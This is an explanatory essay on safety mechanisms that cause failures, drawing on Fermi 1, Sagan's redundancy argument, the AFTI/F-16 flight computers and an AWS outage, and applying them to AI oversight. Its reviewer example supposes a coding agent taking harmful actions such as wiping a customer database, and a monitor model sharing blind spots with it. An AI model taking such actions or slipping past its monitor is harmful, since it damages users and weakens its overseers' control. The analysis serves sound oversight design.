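# When added safety machinery introduces more failure modes than it removes

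## What an added safeguard is, and how one melted reactor fuel

A safeguard is any part, rule or review step added to a system to prevent or limit harm. Fire doors and backup pumps are safeguards, and so is an AI model that checks another model's work. Each is also something else that can break, and sometimes a safeguard causes the accident it was meant to prevent. Reliability engineers have worried about this for decades. Designers of AI oversight have the same problem, because they also keep adding safeguards, and it isn't obvious when another one will do more harm than good.

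### The plates at Fermi 1

Enrico Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie south of Detroit, was a fast breeder, a type of nuclear reactor that makes new fuel while it runs. Liquid sodium cooled its core. The sodium entered sideways at the bottom of the vessel, into a space called the inlet plenum, where a steel cone helped turn the flow upwards. It then passed through holes in a support plate and up through the fuel, which sat in long bundles called subassemblies. Anything that covered a hole would cut off coolant to the bundle above it.

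The cone was also there to spread out molten fuel. If the sodium stopped flowing altogether, the core would melt and drip into the plenum, where enough fuel in one heap could restart the chain reaction. Zirconium melts at a higher temperature than stainless steel, so the builders covered the cone with six zirconium plates. Lochbaum (2013) describes the plates as a safety upgrade in *Meltdown Proof*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Each plate was about a millimetre thick and held down by three screws.

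Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates the addition of the plates to 1959, which fits Lochbaum's "toward the end of the plant's construction". It is unclear who asked for them. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes only that "someone" raised the worry about molten fuel. The obvious candidate is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety, but its 1962 report neither shows that it asked for the plates nor rules it out. *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* gives examples of additions that high-power operation would require, including a protective dome and instruments to detect fission products in the sodium, but does not mention the plates. The omission is only weak evidence that the committee didn't ask for them, since nobody would list plates that were already in place.

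The reactor first ran in August 1963 and stayed at very low power for more than two years. The operators then raised the power in steps. On 8 July 1966 it reached 100 megawatts of heat, half its licensed limit, according to Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, a monthly series from the plant's engineers. In June the sodium leaving some subassemblies had already been 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected. During a 60-hour run in August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter than that leaving the others. The staff couldn't tell whether the fuel was at fault or the thermocouples, the sensors that measured the temperature. To find out, they moved four subassemblies to other places in the core, and on 4 October they started the reactor again.

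By the middle of the next afternoon the high readings were back. The control rods, which limit the reaction by absorbing neutrons, were also further out of the core than they should have been at such low power. Nobody knew yet that some of the fuel had melted out of position, and that the reactor needed its rods further out to keep going. At 3:09 pm the radiation monitors in the ventilation ducts raised an alarm, and dampers closed automatically to seal the ducts. Monitors in four other areas also read high. The operators shut the reactor down. About 40 per cent of one subassembly and about 25 per cent of another had melted.

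Sources disagree on how much power the reactor was making at the time. Lochbaum gave 50 per cent in 2013 and about 15 per cent in 2016, and Touran gives about 30. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (Tashimo, 1970) gives 31 megawatts of heat, which is 15.5 per cent of the licensed 200 megawatts, so the lowest figure looks right. The 50 per cent figure probably comes from the summer runs at 100 megawatts, and the 30 per cent figure may be 31 megawatts mistaken for a percentage.

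### Which plate, and how much of the flow

Investigators took more than a year to find the cause. In September 1967 they saw a crumpled piece of metal in the plenum. The press took it for a beer can, but in January 1968 the investigators tentatively identified it as one of the six plates. The search created more debris when an inspection mirror broke off its post inside the vessel and the viewing tubes apparently scraped aluminium shavings into the plenum.

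Lochbaum and Touran both write that the blockage cut the flow to the two subassemblies by about 97 per cent. The engineers had more difficulty establishing that figure than these short accounts suggest. According to Costello's report for April 1968, calculations showed that melting required a blockage of 95 per cent in one subassembly and 96 per cent in the other. To test whether the plate could have blocked that much flow, the engineers built a water rig with a mock-up of the support plate. They pumped 100 gallons a minute through each hole, held either the original plate or a copy against the underside of the mock-up, and measured the flow in two neighbouring holes.

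| Object against the holes | Flow blocked in the two holes |
|---|---|
| Accurate copy, first try | 86% and 81% |
| Accurate copy, second try | 65% and 72% |
| The same copy, somewhat flattened | 97% and 97% |
| Real plate, first try | 88% and 28% |
| Real plate, second try | 90% and 30% |
| Real plate, higher pressure | 92% and 30% |

The 97 per cent figure therefore comes from a flattened copy of the plate, and the real plate never came close to cutting off the flow to two holes at once. Costello still called this a reasonable verification because rough handling during removal could have bent the plate out of its earlier shape, but that judgment seems generous.

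The engineers later found a second plate. Costello's report for November 1968 describes it as bent and flattened, and clinging to the underside of the support plate, directly below four holes and partly below eight more. It fell when the viewing equipment touched it. Costello thought this plate was more likely than the first to have blocked the flow, and the rig had needed a flat plate to reach 97 per cent. That figure may well be correct, but for the second plate rather than the first. However, nobody knew when the second plate had come loose, and an earlier search of the plenum had not found it. The general finding is the same either way, because one zirconium plate or the other covered the holes, and both were there only for safety.

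The staff considered nailing down the remaining plates with pins fired from a powder-charged tool, and showed on a test piece that this would work. Instead, they melted the screw heads with an electric arc, removed the plates and did not replace them. According to Lochbaum, later analysis had judged a complete loss of flow, the accident the plates were meant to guard against, to be impossible. The plates had themselves caused a smaller loss of flow.

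By the time the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) approved the restart, the operator had added more safety equipment. It had put flow guards on the inlets of every subassembly in the high-pressure part of the core. It had also installed a delayed-neutron monitor and a "malfunction detection analyzer", a computer system that, in Touran's description, would check every five seconds whether the reactor was behaving as the operators should expect. These additions dealt with an accident that had actually happened. Touran also mentions that most later reactors have a neater remedy, inlets with holes on the sides, which a loose sheet of metal can hardly cover. This design removes the failure by changing the shape of a part the reactor needs anyway.

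### The engineers' terms

A *failure mode* is one way a part or system can go wrong. A zirconium plate could stay in place and melt through, or come off and cover a hole. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the accident if they had considered the second failure mode in their review.

Safeguards go wrong in two standard ways. In a *missed action*, which engineers call a failure of omission, or Type 1, the safeguard does not act when it should. An example would be if the dampers at Fermi 1 had stayed open with radiation in the ducts. In a *false action*, which engineers call a failure of commission, or Type 2, the safeguard acts when it should not, as when dampers close on a faulty reading. (Statisticians number their errors the other way round.) The loose plate did its damage just by being there, so anyone who counts only missed and false actions will overlook it.

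A *monitor* is a part that watches another part and can raise an alarm or stop it. Fermi 1 had thermocouples to monitor the sodium and radiation monitors for the air. An *interlock* is a device that blocks an action until set conditions are met. An interlock could have held the control rods in place while any subassembly ran far hotter than its neighbours. This would have prevented the operators from continuing to raise the power on 5 October while they puzzled over the readings.

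*Redundancy* means having extra parts that can do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. For example, the radiation monitors showed high readings in five places, so a single broken instrument could not explain the alarm. Engineers disagree about how much redundancy helps in general. One limit is *common-cause failure*, where one cause disables several safeguards at once. The thermocouples came close to this because, once the staff suspected that the sensors were faulty, they gave less weight to every high temperature reading, however many sensors showed one.

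A *patch* is an addition that blocks one observed failure without changing what produced it. Fastening the plates down would have been a patch, because thin sheets of metal would still have been upstream of the coolant holes. *Ablation* means running a system with one part removed to see what that part contributes. Fermi 1 ran again without its plates, but we learn little from that ablation because the accident they were meant for never happened.

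### Rewards, reward models and oversight schemes

All of this carries over to AI, but explaining how takes some background on training. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. When developers train a model on a reward, it attempts a task many times and a program gives each attempt a score, which is the reward. A training procedure then shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. This kind of training does not teach anything the score leaves out.

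Developers therefore often build the score from several components, called *reward terms*:

R = R_task + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Here R_task might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. R₁ might be a deduction for deleting files that the user never mentioned, and w₁ sets how heavily the deduction counts. A term like this is a safeguard because someone adds it to prevent harm, and like other safeguards it can misfire. If the deduction is too heavy, the model may learn to leave files that it should delete.

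A program can check whether tests pass. It can't so easily check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal sensible, and people are far too slow to score millions of attempts by hand. The usual answer is a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict human judgements, whose score then serves as the reward. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which one they prefer. They then fit the reward model so that its scores, s_A and s_B, reproduce those choices under a formula such as

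P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time when A scores 2 points higher. Training then adjusts the model to increase a prediction of what people would say, which can be wrong, especially for kinds of answer that the raters never saw.

An *oversight scheme* is a procedure by which people, often helped by AI, judge what an AI system does. It can be as simple as an engineer reading a hundred randomly chosen records of the system's work each morning, or as elaborate as one model reading everything, a second model checking the first, and a person ruling on the cases where they disagree. The judgements may be used as rewards in training, or only to decide whether an action goes ahead. Each step is a safeguard with its own failure modes.

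### The reviewer example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands without a person approving each step. The agent takes 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful, such as wiping a customer database or publishing a password. Someone proposes adding a second model, the reviewer, which would read every action before it runs and could stop it. The reviewer would catch 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stop 0.1 per cent of the rest.

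On an average day, the reviewer stops 9 harmful actions and lets 1 through, which is a missed action. It also stops 0.1 per cent of the 999,990 harmless actions, or about 1,000, and these stops are false actions. The reviewer is both a monitor and an interlock, because no action runs until the reviewer has passed it. If the company builds the agent and the reviewer from the same underlying model, a single blind spot could cause a common-cause failure by defeating both. The two percentages exclude any effects the reviewer might have just by being present, and an effect of that kind melted the fuel at Fermi 1.

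To assess the reviewer, or any safeguard like it, we start with the engineering record. We then list the failures the safeguard introduces and weigh them against the ones it removes. Next, we check whether it would fail together with the other layers, and allow for how people will behave once it is there. After that, we examine any added reward terms or oversight rules, and ask whether the growing complexity means that someone has misread the problem. Finally, we run the system with parts removed and decide what to keep.

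## What the engineering record shows about safeguards that backfire

Knowing how often safeguards cause accidents would help anyone deciding whether to add one, but Fermi 1 is only a single case. Sociologists, political scientists and engineers have argued about the question for more than forty years without producing a rate. They have had more success explaining how these accidents happen and what makes them more likely.

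### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), he argues that some accidents come from the way a system fits together, so better parts or more careful operators would not prevent them.

Small failures happen constantly in any large plant, and backups cover most of them. They become dangerous when several affect each other in ways nobody planned. Perrow calls a system's tendency to produce such interactions *interactive complexity*. One of his cases is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine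 room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not connected the cargo to the engines, but the two were close together. The crew then spread the fire by spraying it with water, perhaps without realising that oil was burning.

The other half of the argument is *tight coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow quickly and in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and operators can't pause the process or isolate a failed part. Designers have to build in every buffer and backup beforehand, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can often improvise a substitute when something breaks. If failures interact in a tightly coupled system, the disturbance spreads before anyone understands it, and the operators or the safety systems may make it worse.

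The systems that most need built-in safety devices are also the ones where a device can most easily do harm. Every device adds parts, and more parts can interact in more ways. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-cause failures on complexity that designers had often added to reduce such failures.

Backups also need something to manage them. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) gives the example of an airliner that loses an engine in flight. An electronic supervisor has to detect the loss, cut off fuel to the dead engine, and adjust the rudder and remaining thrust to keep the plane on course. Duplicating the supervisor would require something else to manage the duplicates, so the system always depends on some part that must work without a backup.

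Safeguards can also tighten coupling. In the reviewer example, the coding agent could originally keep working regardless of what happened to other models. Once every action needs the reviewer's approval, a reviewer outage stops all the agent's work.

Perrow concludes that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that nobody should build such systems if their accidents could be catastrophic. But he also warns that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency" and that these accidents may be rare. This makes the theory hard to test, since a long run without an accident doesn't count against it. It also means an assessor can use the theory to decide where to look for trouble, but not to estimate how much to expect.

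### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, and described three ways that redundancy in general can backfire.

Sagan calls one of them *common-mode error*: an added part may fail in a way that takes all the others with it. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's illustration, which is about aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose that each engine has a probability p of failing during a flight, that a fraction c of those failures destroys the aircraft, and that one working engine is enough to fly on.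 With n engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ.

The part before the plus sign is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, which rises with every engine added. The last term is the chance that all the engines stop without destroying anything, which falls as engines are added. Sagan assumed c was 40 per cent. The table shows losses per million flights for that value and two lower ones, with p set at 1 per cent. That is far too high for a real engine but keeps the numbers readable.

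| Engines | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 298 | 8,020 |
| 3 | 1 | 301 | 11,952 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 400 | 15,904 |

If 40 per cent of engine failures bring down the whole aircraft, as in Sagan's example, three engines are more dangerous than one. Sagan chose that figure for illustration. At 1 per cent, a second engine prevents 97 per cent of the losses expected with one engine, and a third adds no further benefit. Sagan reports that Boeing did a similar analysis for its 777 and concluded that two engines would be safer than three or more.

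Unlike machines, people are prone to *social shirking*. A guard who knows there are other guards may leave the work to them. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. This remains a suspicion because nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

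*Overcompensation* means taking more risk because a safeguard is there. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The joint had a secondary ring in case the primary one leaked, but the cold weakened both. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring.

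There are other explanations for that decision. The official inquiry stressed the pressure to launch on schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA had learned from its rules to accept risks until somebody proved them extreme. A Thiokol manager's testimony that the secondary ring answered the engineers' worry supports Sagan's account. But his account doesn't rule out the other two, or show whether a shuttle with only one ring per joint would have stayed on the ground.

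Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer to simulate the three mechanisms at a site that keeps hiring guards. Common-mode error, here guards who secretly work for the attackers, made security worse. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to common-mode error.

The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but is not independent evidence that the argument is true. In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan explains that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, so each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches its target. Much of that result comes from assuming a fixed capacity, which a real site could expand.

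### How four snubbers became thousands

The examples so far involve one or two extra parts, but an institution can keep adding them. For *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky (1987) interviewed staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, and found that for years the commission had added safety measures wherever it could.

One example is the snubber, a hydraulic or mechanical device that anchors a pipe to the reactor building to protect it in the rare event of an earthquake. An inspector said that four snubbers had become 4,000 or 5,000, and that the list of them took up about a third of some plants' technical specifications. Snubbers can themselves fail. They also get in the way of pipe inspections, and staff who remove them for inspection may misalign them when putting them back. Even a snubber that works perfectly makes the piping more rigid,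 which increases the stress on it during routine startups and shutdowns, when the pipes heat up or cool down by hundreds of degrees.

Nichols and Wildavsky document well why the number of snubbers kept growing. Early regulators could not calculate the safety of a whole plant, but they could point to each requirement they had imposed. When one company adopted a good practice, the agency urged the others to adopt it too. Nichols and Wildavsky do not report an accident that snubbers caused, and they write that nobody knows how safe the policy left the plants, so their article can't show that snubbers did more harm than good overall.

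There was much less pressure in the other direction, though the paper gives an exception. A Florida utility offered to start its emergency diesel generators and run them without load whenever its power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. The commission's staff decided against requiring this because such starts could make the generators less dependable in a real emergency. The staff had weighed a safeguard's benefit against the risk it added, which the commission rarely did, according to the paper.

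### The replies

Perrow's critics mostly accept that safety devices can cause accidents. In the MIT paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson call his argument about redundancy compelling but object that he considers no other engineering remedy. If every safety improvement adds parts, complexity has to grow. But engineers can also remove the hazard, by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or separating two processes so that trouble in one can't reach the other.

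Engineers can also design constraints, which limit what a system can do. A plug that fits only the correct socket prevents a wiring error without a sensor, an alarm or a second person to check. The redesigned reactor inlets that followed Fermi 1 work similarly. These remedies often make a system simpler, and Dulac and colleagues say the most cost-effective ones frequently do.

This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it is less helpful to someone assessing a particular safeguard. The paper's list of alternatives also includes monitoring and "interlocks of various kinds", both of which add parts that can fail. Designers also can't always remove the hazard. A coding agent without permission to delete files can't wipe a database, but it also can't do some of the work the company bought it for.

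Researchers known as the high-reliability school are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including two US aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed the good records to agreement that safety matters, constant learning and training, authority for junior staff to act in an emergency, and extensive redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people, overseen by an officer, control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. They argue that Perrow's inevitable accidents mostly don't happen where people organise the work well, and that overlapping checks are part of the reason.

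Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a plane's landing or divert it. On this view, the school has found that redundancy works in loosely coupled systems, which Perrow could accept. The reply is persuasive for air traffic control, but it risks being circular. Complexity and coupling have no agreed measure, so a defender of Perrow can always decide afterwards that a safe system must have been loosely coupled.

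The carriers also show that a safeguard's powers matter. The junior sailor can call off a landing but can't order one. If the sailor calls one off by mistake, the plane usually just flies another circuit and burns some more fuel, so the navy can give many people that power.

Reliability engineers have defended redundancy on more technical grounds. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agree that backups rarely fail independently, but say that adding one still generally lowers a system's chance of failure. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article overemphasised redundancy's pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan takes that article to be Sagan's.

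Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, calculate how much redundancy is worth having at different rates of common-cause failure. They call unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided. The engine table supports them, because a second engine helps in every column and only the value of a third is in dispute. Marais also co-wrote the MIT paper, so the two sides may disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

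### What accident records leave out

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. The systems' designers expected individual machines to fail and wrote safeguards called error handlers, pieces of code that run when something goes wrong. The study drew a random sample of 198 failures from 17,216 reports, after filtering out minor, old and test failures. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly.

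Many of the mistakes were basic. In 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only logged the error, contained a programmer's note to finish it later, or shut down the whole cluster in response to far too broad a class of errors. In another 23 per cent, the handling was so wrong that running the code in a test or reviewing it more carefully would have exposed the fault. These figures alone do not show that error handlers cause most disasters or that software would be safer with fewer of them.

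The 92 per cent figure is the share of catastrophes that involved a bad handler. It doesn't show that handlers do more harm than good, because it doesn't measure how often they lead to catastrophe or how often they prevent one. Suppose a system meets a million errors a year that would each cause an outage if nothing handled them. The handlers deal with all but 44, and 4 more outages have other causes. Faulty handling then accounts for 92 per cent of the outages, yet removing the handlers would cause about a million more.

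The figure also combines two kinds of failure, only one of which clearly counts as a safeguard backfiring. A handler that shuts down a whole cluster over a minor error creates an outage that would not otherwise have happened. An empty handler does nothing when an error occurs, which may leave users no worse off than if nobody had written it.

Almost all the evidence in this field lacks the same denominator, the number of accidents that safeguards prevented. Investigators write a report when a safeguard causes an accident, but when one prevents an accident there is often nothing to record. Aviation has partly filled this gap with a confidential reporting system, which by Perrow's account received over 4,000 reports of incidents and near accidents a year. But reporting is voluntary, so even this system doesn't provide the missing count.

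Retelling distorts the record further. Accidents caused by safety devices make memorable stories, so writers keep repeating the same few cases. Dulac and colleagues also use Fermi 1, and write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but it later ran again.

The record also misses some of the harm that safeguards cause. If a pipe cracks after years of extra stress from its snubbers, the report may list only a pipe failure. Even so, the unrecorded successes probably outnumber the unrecorded harms by a wide margin. Downer calls redundancy the single most important engineering tool for reliability in complex, safety-critical technologies. Engineers have built airliners around redundancy for decades, and it would be strange if it usually made the aircraft less safe.

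### A starting expectation

Based on the record, an assessor who has not yet looked at the details should expect a new safeguard to reduce the harm it targets, but by less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict. The chance that it does more harm than good is well below half but too high to ignore. An assessor who needs a number could start at about 10 per cent, although no dataset supports that figure and a reasonable person might choose 3 or 20 per cent.

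The estimate should rise considerably if a safeguard can cause the loss by itself, as an engine fire can, or if it acts on a process that nobody can pause. It should also rise if the safeguard is the latest of many, or if nobody has tested what it does when something goes wrong. The software study suggests that this lack of testing is common and easy to fix. Yuan and colleagues built a simple program to look for the bad patterns in error handlers, and estimated that using it and fixing what it found would have prevented over 30 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

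The company in the reviewer example can start with a fairly low estimate of the risk, because most of the coding agent's actions can wait a few seconds and the reviewer can only stop them, much as the sailor can only call off a landing. The company should still expect fewer than the promised 9 catches a day if the agent and the reviewer share blind spots. It should raise its estimate if someone proposes letting the reviewer rewrite commands or undo finished work, because the reviewer could then wipe the database itself.

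## Listing the failures a safeguard brings with it

Engineers often study how a machine can fail by drawing up a table, an exercise called a failure modes and effects analysis. Each row names a part, one way it can fail, and the effect on the rest of the machine. The method also works for safeguards, as long as the table includes the safeguard's own parts. Engineers can easily list the ways a safeguard can stop working but leave out the harm it can do while working as designed.

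Five questions bring out most of the missing rows:

1. Can the part break?
2. Can it act wrongly?
3. If it has a twin, can the two disagree when both are healthy?
4. Can it disturb the parts around it?
5. Can it do harm while somebody is testing it?

The zirconium plate at Fermi 1 broke loose and then disturbed the fuel next to it. A NASA test aircraft in the 1980s had all five kinds of trouble, which its engineers recorded in unusual detail.

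### Three computers and a backup

The AFTI/F-16 (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration) was a modified fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy used to test new flight controls. Computers moved its control surfaces in response to signals from the pilot's stick and pedals. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) gives the fullest account of the tests.

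The specification allowed the flight controls to cause one loss of control in ten million flight hours. The aircraft also had to keep flying after any two failures. Earlier designs needed four computers for that, because if one of three fails and the remaining two disagree, it isn't obvious which is right. The contractor, General Dynamics, used three computers and added software to work out which one had failed. An analogue backup that shared none of their software was there in case all three went wrong.

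Each of the three computers constantly read the sensors, calculated where the control surfaces should go, and compared its results with those of the other two. If one computer's command differed by more than 15 per cent of the full range for about 62 milliseconds, the software marked that command as failed. If three of a computer's commands failed, the software marked the whole computer as failed.

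The three computers did not run in step, so each read the sensors at a slightly different moment. This was also a safeguard against common-cause failure. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) reports that the developers chose it because they believed lightning or electromagnetic interference was more likely to knock out synchronised computers all at once.

But it weakened the comparison. When the aircraft manoeuvred hard, readings changed between one computer's sample and another's, so healthy computers appeared to disagree. The engineers had to loosen the 15 per cent limit for fast-moving control surfaces. Even the basic limit let a faulty computer move the horizontal tail by 3.75 degrees before anything cut it off. At high speed near the ground, that meant a jolt of more than 3 g, well beyond what the specification allowed.

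### One real fault and fifteen false ones

According to Mackall, the comparisons found one real fault in 175 hours of flight, a pin that had slipped back in the aircraft's wiring. They also produced fifteen false alarms caused by the design. The report's table doesn't quite match these counts. It lists fifteen kinds of failure indication, including the real fault. Three of the other fourteen have no known cause, so the design may not have caused those. But one kind occurred five times and another "many times", so there must have been more than fifteen false alarms.

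The ratio looks bad partly because the hardware rarely failed. Counting ground time, each computer averaged 6,200 hours between failures, against a predicted 1,200, so the comparisons had very little to catch. The pilot could clear most of the false alarms with a reset, but others permanently removed some of the redundancy, and the team had to restrict how the aircraft flew until it had corrected the software.

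The team had made a list of possible failures before the flights. It covered 34 components, and most of its planned tests switched a part off or drove it to its limit. It didn't include the case where all three computers worked but a comparison was mistaken. The specification had the same gap. Mackall points out that it set requirements for component failures but didn't address false detections of failure.

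### Flight 44

The worst false alarm came on flight 44, when the pilot was flying at 170 knots with full rudder pedal. Below that speed, the software faded out the pedal commands to keep the aircraft controllable. Sensor noise and the difference in timing left the three computers with airspeeds 3 knots apart, so each applied a different share of the pedal command.

Each computer then used its share as the starting value of an integrator, a calculation that adds up its input over time. The computers' commands to the canards, two small fins near the front of the aircraft, gradually diverged. Each computer detected a mismatch with the other two and marked both as failed.

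The analogue backup should have taken over at that point, but it didn't, because the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures as impossible and the software had no response to them. The pilot couldn't reset the system either. *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) adds that one computer was sending data to the rest of the aircraft while a different one was receiving, so the pilot couldn't tell what state the controls were in. No hardware had failed, and the aircraft landed safely on a single computer.

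Within 175 hours, two of the three computers appeared to have broken when they had not. Someone could easily have thought a double failure impossible, because at one failure per 6,200 hours, and assuming independence, two of the three would break within the same hour about once in 13 million hours. But that calculation does not include computers that only appear to have broken, which is a different failure mode.

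False alarms about single computers on flights 23 and 28 had already raised the worry that timing differences could disable several computers at once. The programme accepted that risk, even though its own software treated such a failure as impossible. When someone rules out an entry on a failure list, the entry should stay there with the reason beside it, so that whoever designs the backup can check whether the reason covers false detections as well as broken parts.

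The usual repair was to make the computers vote on a particular software switch, so that all three would follow the same path through the calculations. The table lists this correction for six entries, including flight 44. One such vote, on a switch in the roll controls, had no effect at first because the programmers had left the old, unvoted value controlling the switch. The change passed its tests, but the failure came back on the first flight that repeated the conditions.

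These votes were patches. Mackall recommends instead that every computer use the same sensor values, read at the same moment, which would remove the source of the disagreement. That would give up some of the lightning protection the developers wanted. Mackall calls the benefits of running the computers out of step "postulated", which is fair, though a year of test flying could hardly have shown whether lightning would disable three synchronised computers together.

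### Relays that cut off a healthy supply

A safeguard can also meet its specification and still cause trouble in a neighboring system. Faults in the emergency generators of other F-16s had sent too much voltage to the flight controls, so the AFTI engineers added relays that would disconnect the supply if the voltage passed 35 volts.

On one flight the pilot practised an engine failure, which meant starting the emergency power unit. The engine was still turning fast, and the surge pushed the output of a small last-resort generator to 36 volts. The relays opened, disconnecting both the main supply lines and the small generator, and left the flight controls on batteries that could last about half an hour. With nothing drawing power from it, the small generator's output then rose to 40 volts, which held the relays open. The pilot abandoned the exercise and landed. Earlier ground tests, run at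 lower engine speeds, had not revealed the problem.

The aircraft needed that small generator only if every other source had failed, yet a surge in it cut off the healthy main supply. The way the relays stayed open should have its own row in the list. For any safeguard that shuts something off, the list should say what allows it to switch back, and whether the shutoff itself changes that condition.

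A fault elsewhere in the aircraft can also disrupt a safeguard. On flight 15 the system that manages the aircraft's weapons, which had no duplicate, developed a fault and asked the flight controls to change mode 50 times a second. The flight controls managed five changes a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Simulations later showed that if the pilot had been manoeuvring, all three flight control computers would have treated the resulting differences between them as failures and handed over to the backup.

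### Why the report still wanted a backup

Despite listing these failures, Mackall concludes that an aircraft like this needs an independent backup, and a more capable one than the AFTI's, even though no digital failure ever brought the AFTI's backup into use.

Ishmael and colleagues explain that the engineers had kept the backup simple so that it would be reliable, and at first didn't plan to include even the feedback that steadies the nose. But a backup has to take over whenever the main system fails. Unlike the main computers, this one did not stop the pilot from pulling the nose up too far, so a handover during a hard manoeuvre was quite likely to end in loss of control. One pilot who tried the backup at Mach 1.2 found the aircraft so unstable from side to side that they switched back. Ishmael and colleagues would add limits on the nose angle and have the main system keep the backup's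 settings matched to the current speed.

The case for having a backup is strong, because the three computers ran the same software and one error in it could disable them all at once. But that case rests on engineering judgement, since the backup never rescued the aircraft and did not take over on the one flight when it should have. An assessor can use a long list of failures to see what to weigh, but a safeguard with such a list can still be worth keeping.

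### How Amazon's address records came to be empty

Software that runs across many machines has the same problem with healthy duplicates. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a large part of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, failed for much of a night and the following day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start of the outage to the software that kept address records up to date.

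DynamoDB is a database service that many other services depend on. Programs find it by name, and the domain name system (DNS), a kind of address book, turns the name into the addresses of working machines. Those machines change all the time, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner wrote plans that listed the addresses to use, and a program called the Enactor put the plans into effect. Three Enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that if one failed the others could carry on. Then, just before midnight Pacific time:

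1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Meanwhile the slow Enactor got round to DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
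5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was the one in use. This removed every address from the record.
6. With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state and no Enactor could apply another. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

They found the cause in about 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. The effects on other services lasted until the afternoon.

The slow Enactor was late but not broken, and the clean-up worked as programmed. This accident needed at least two Enactors, because a single one that worked through its plans in order could not have overwritten a new plan with an old one. It would have had other failures, such as leaving every address out of date whenever its own data centre went down. As on flight 44, redundant parts acted on information of different ages, and the automatic recovery couldn't handle the result.

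A second safeguard caused trouble later that morning. AWS uses health checks to take unresponsive machines out of service. New machines were joining before their network connections were ready, so healthy ones failed a check, left service, passed the next check and came back. This switching overloaded and delayed the health checks, which set off an automatic failover that took still more working capacity out of service. Customers' connection errors cleared up after engineers turned off the failover at 9:36.

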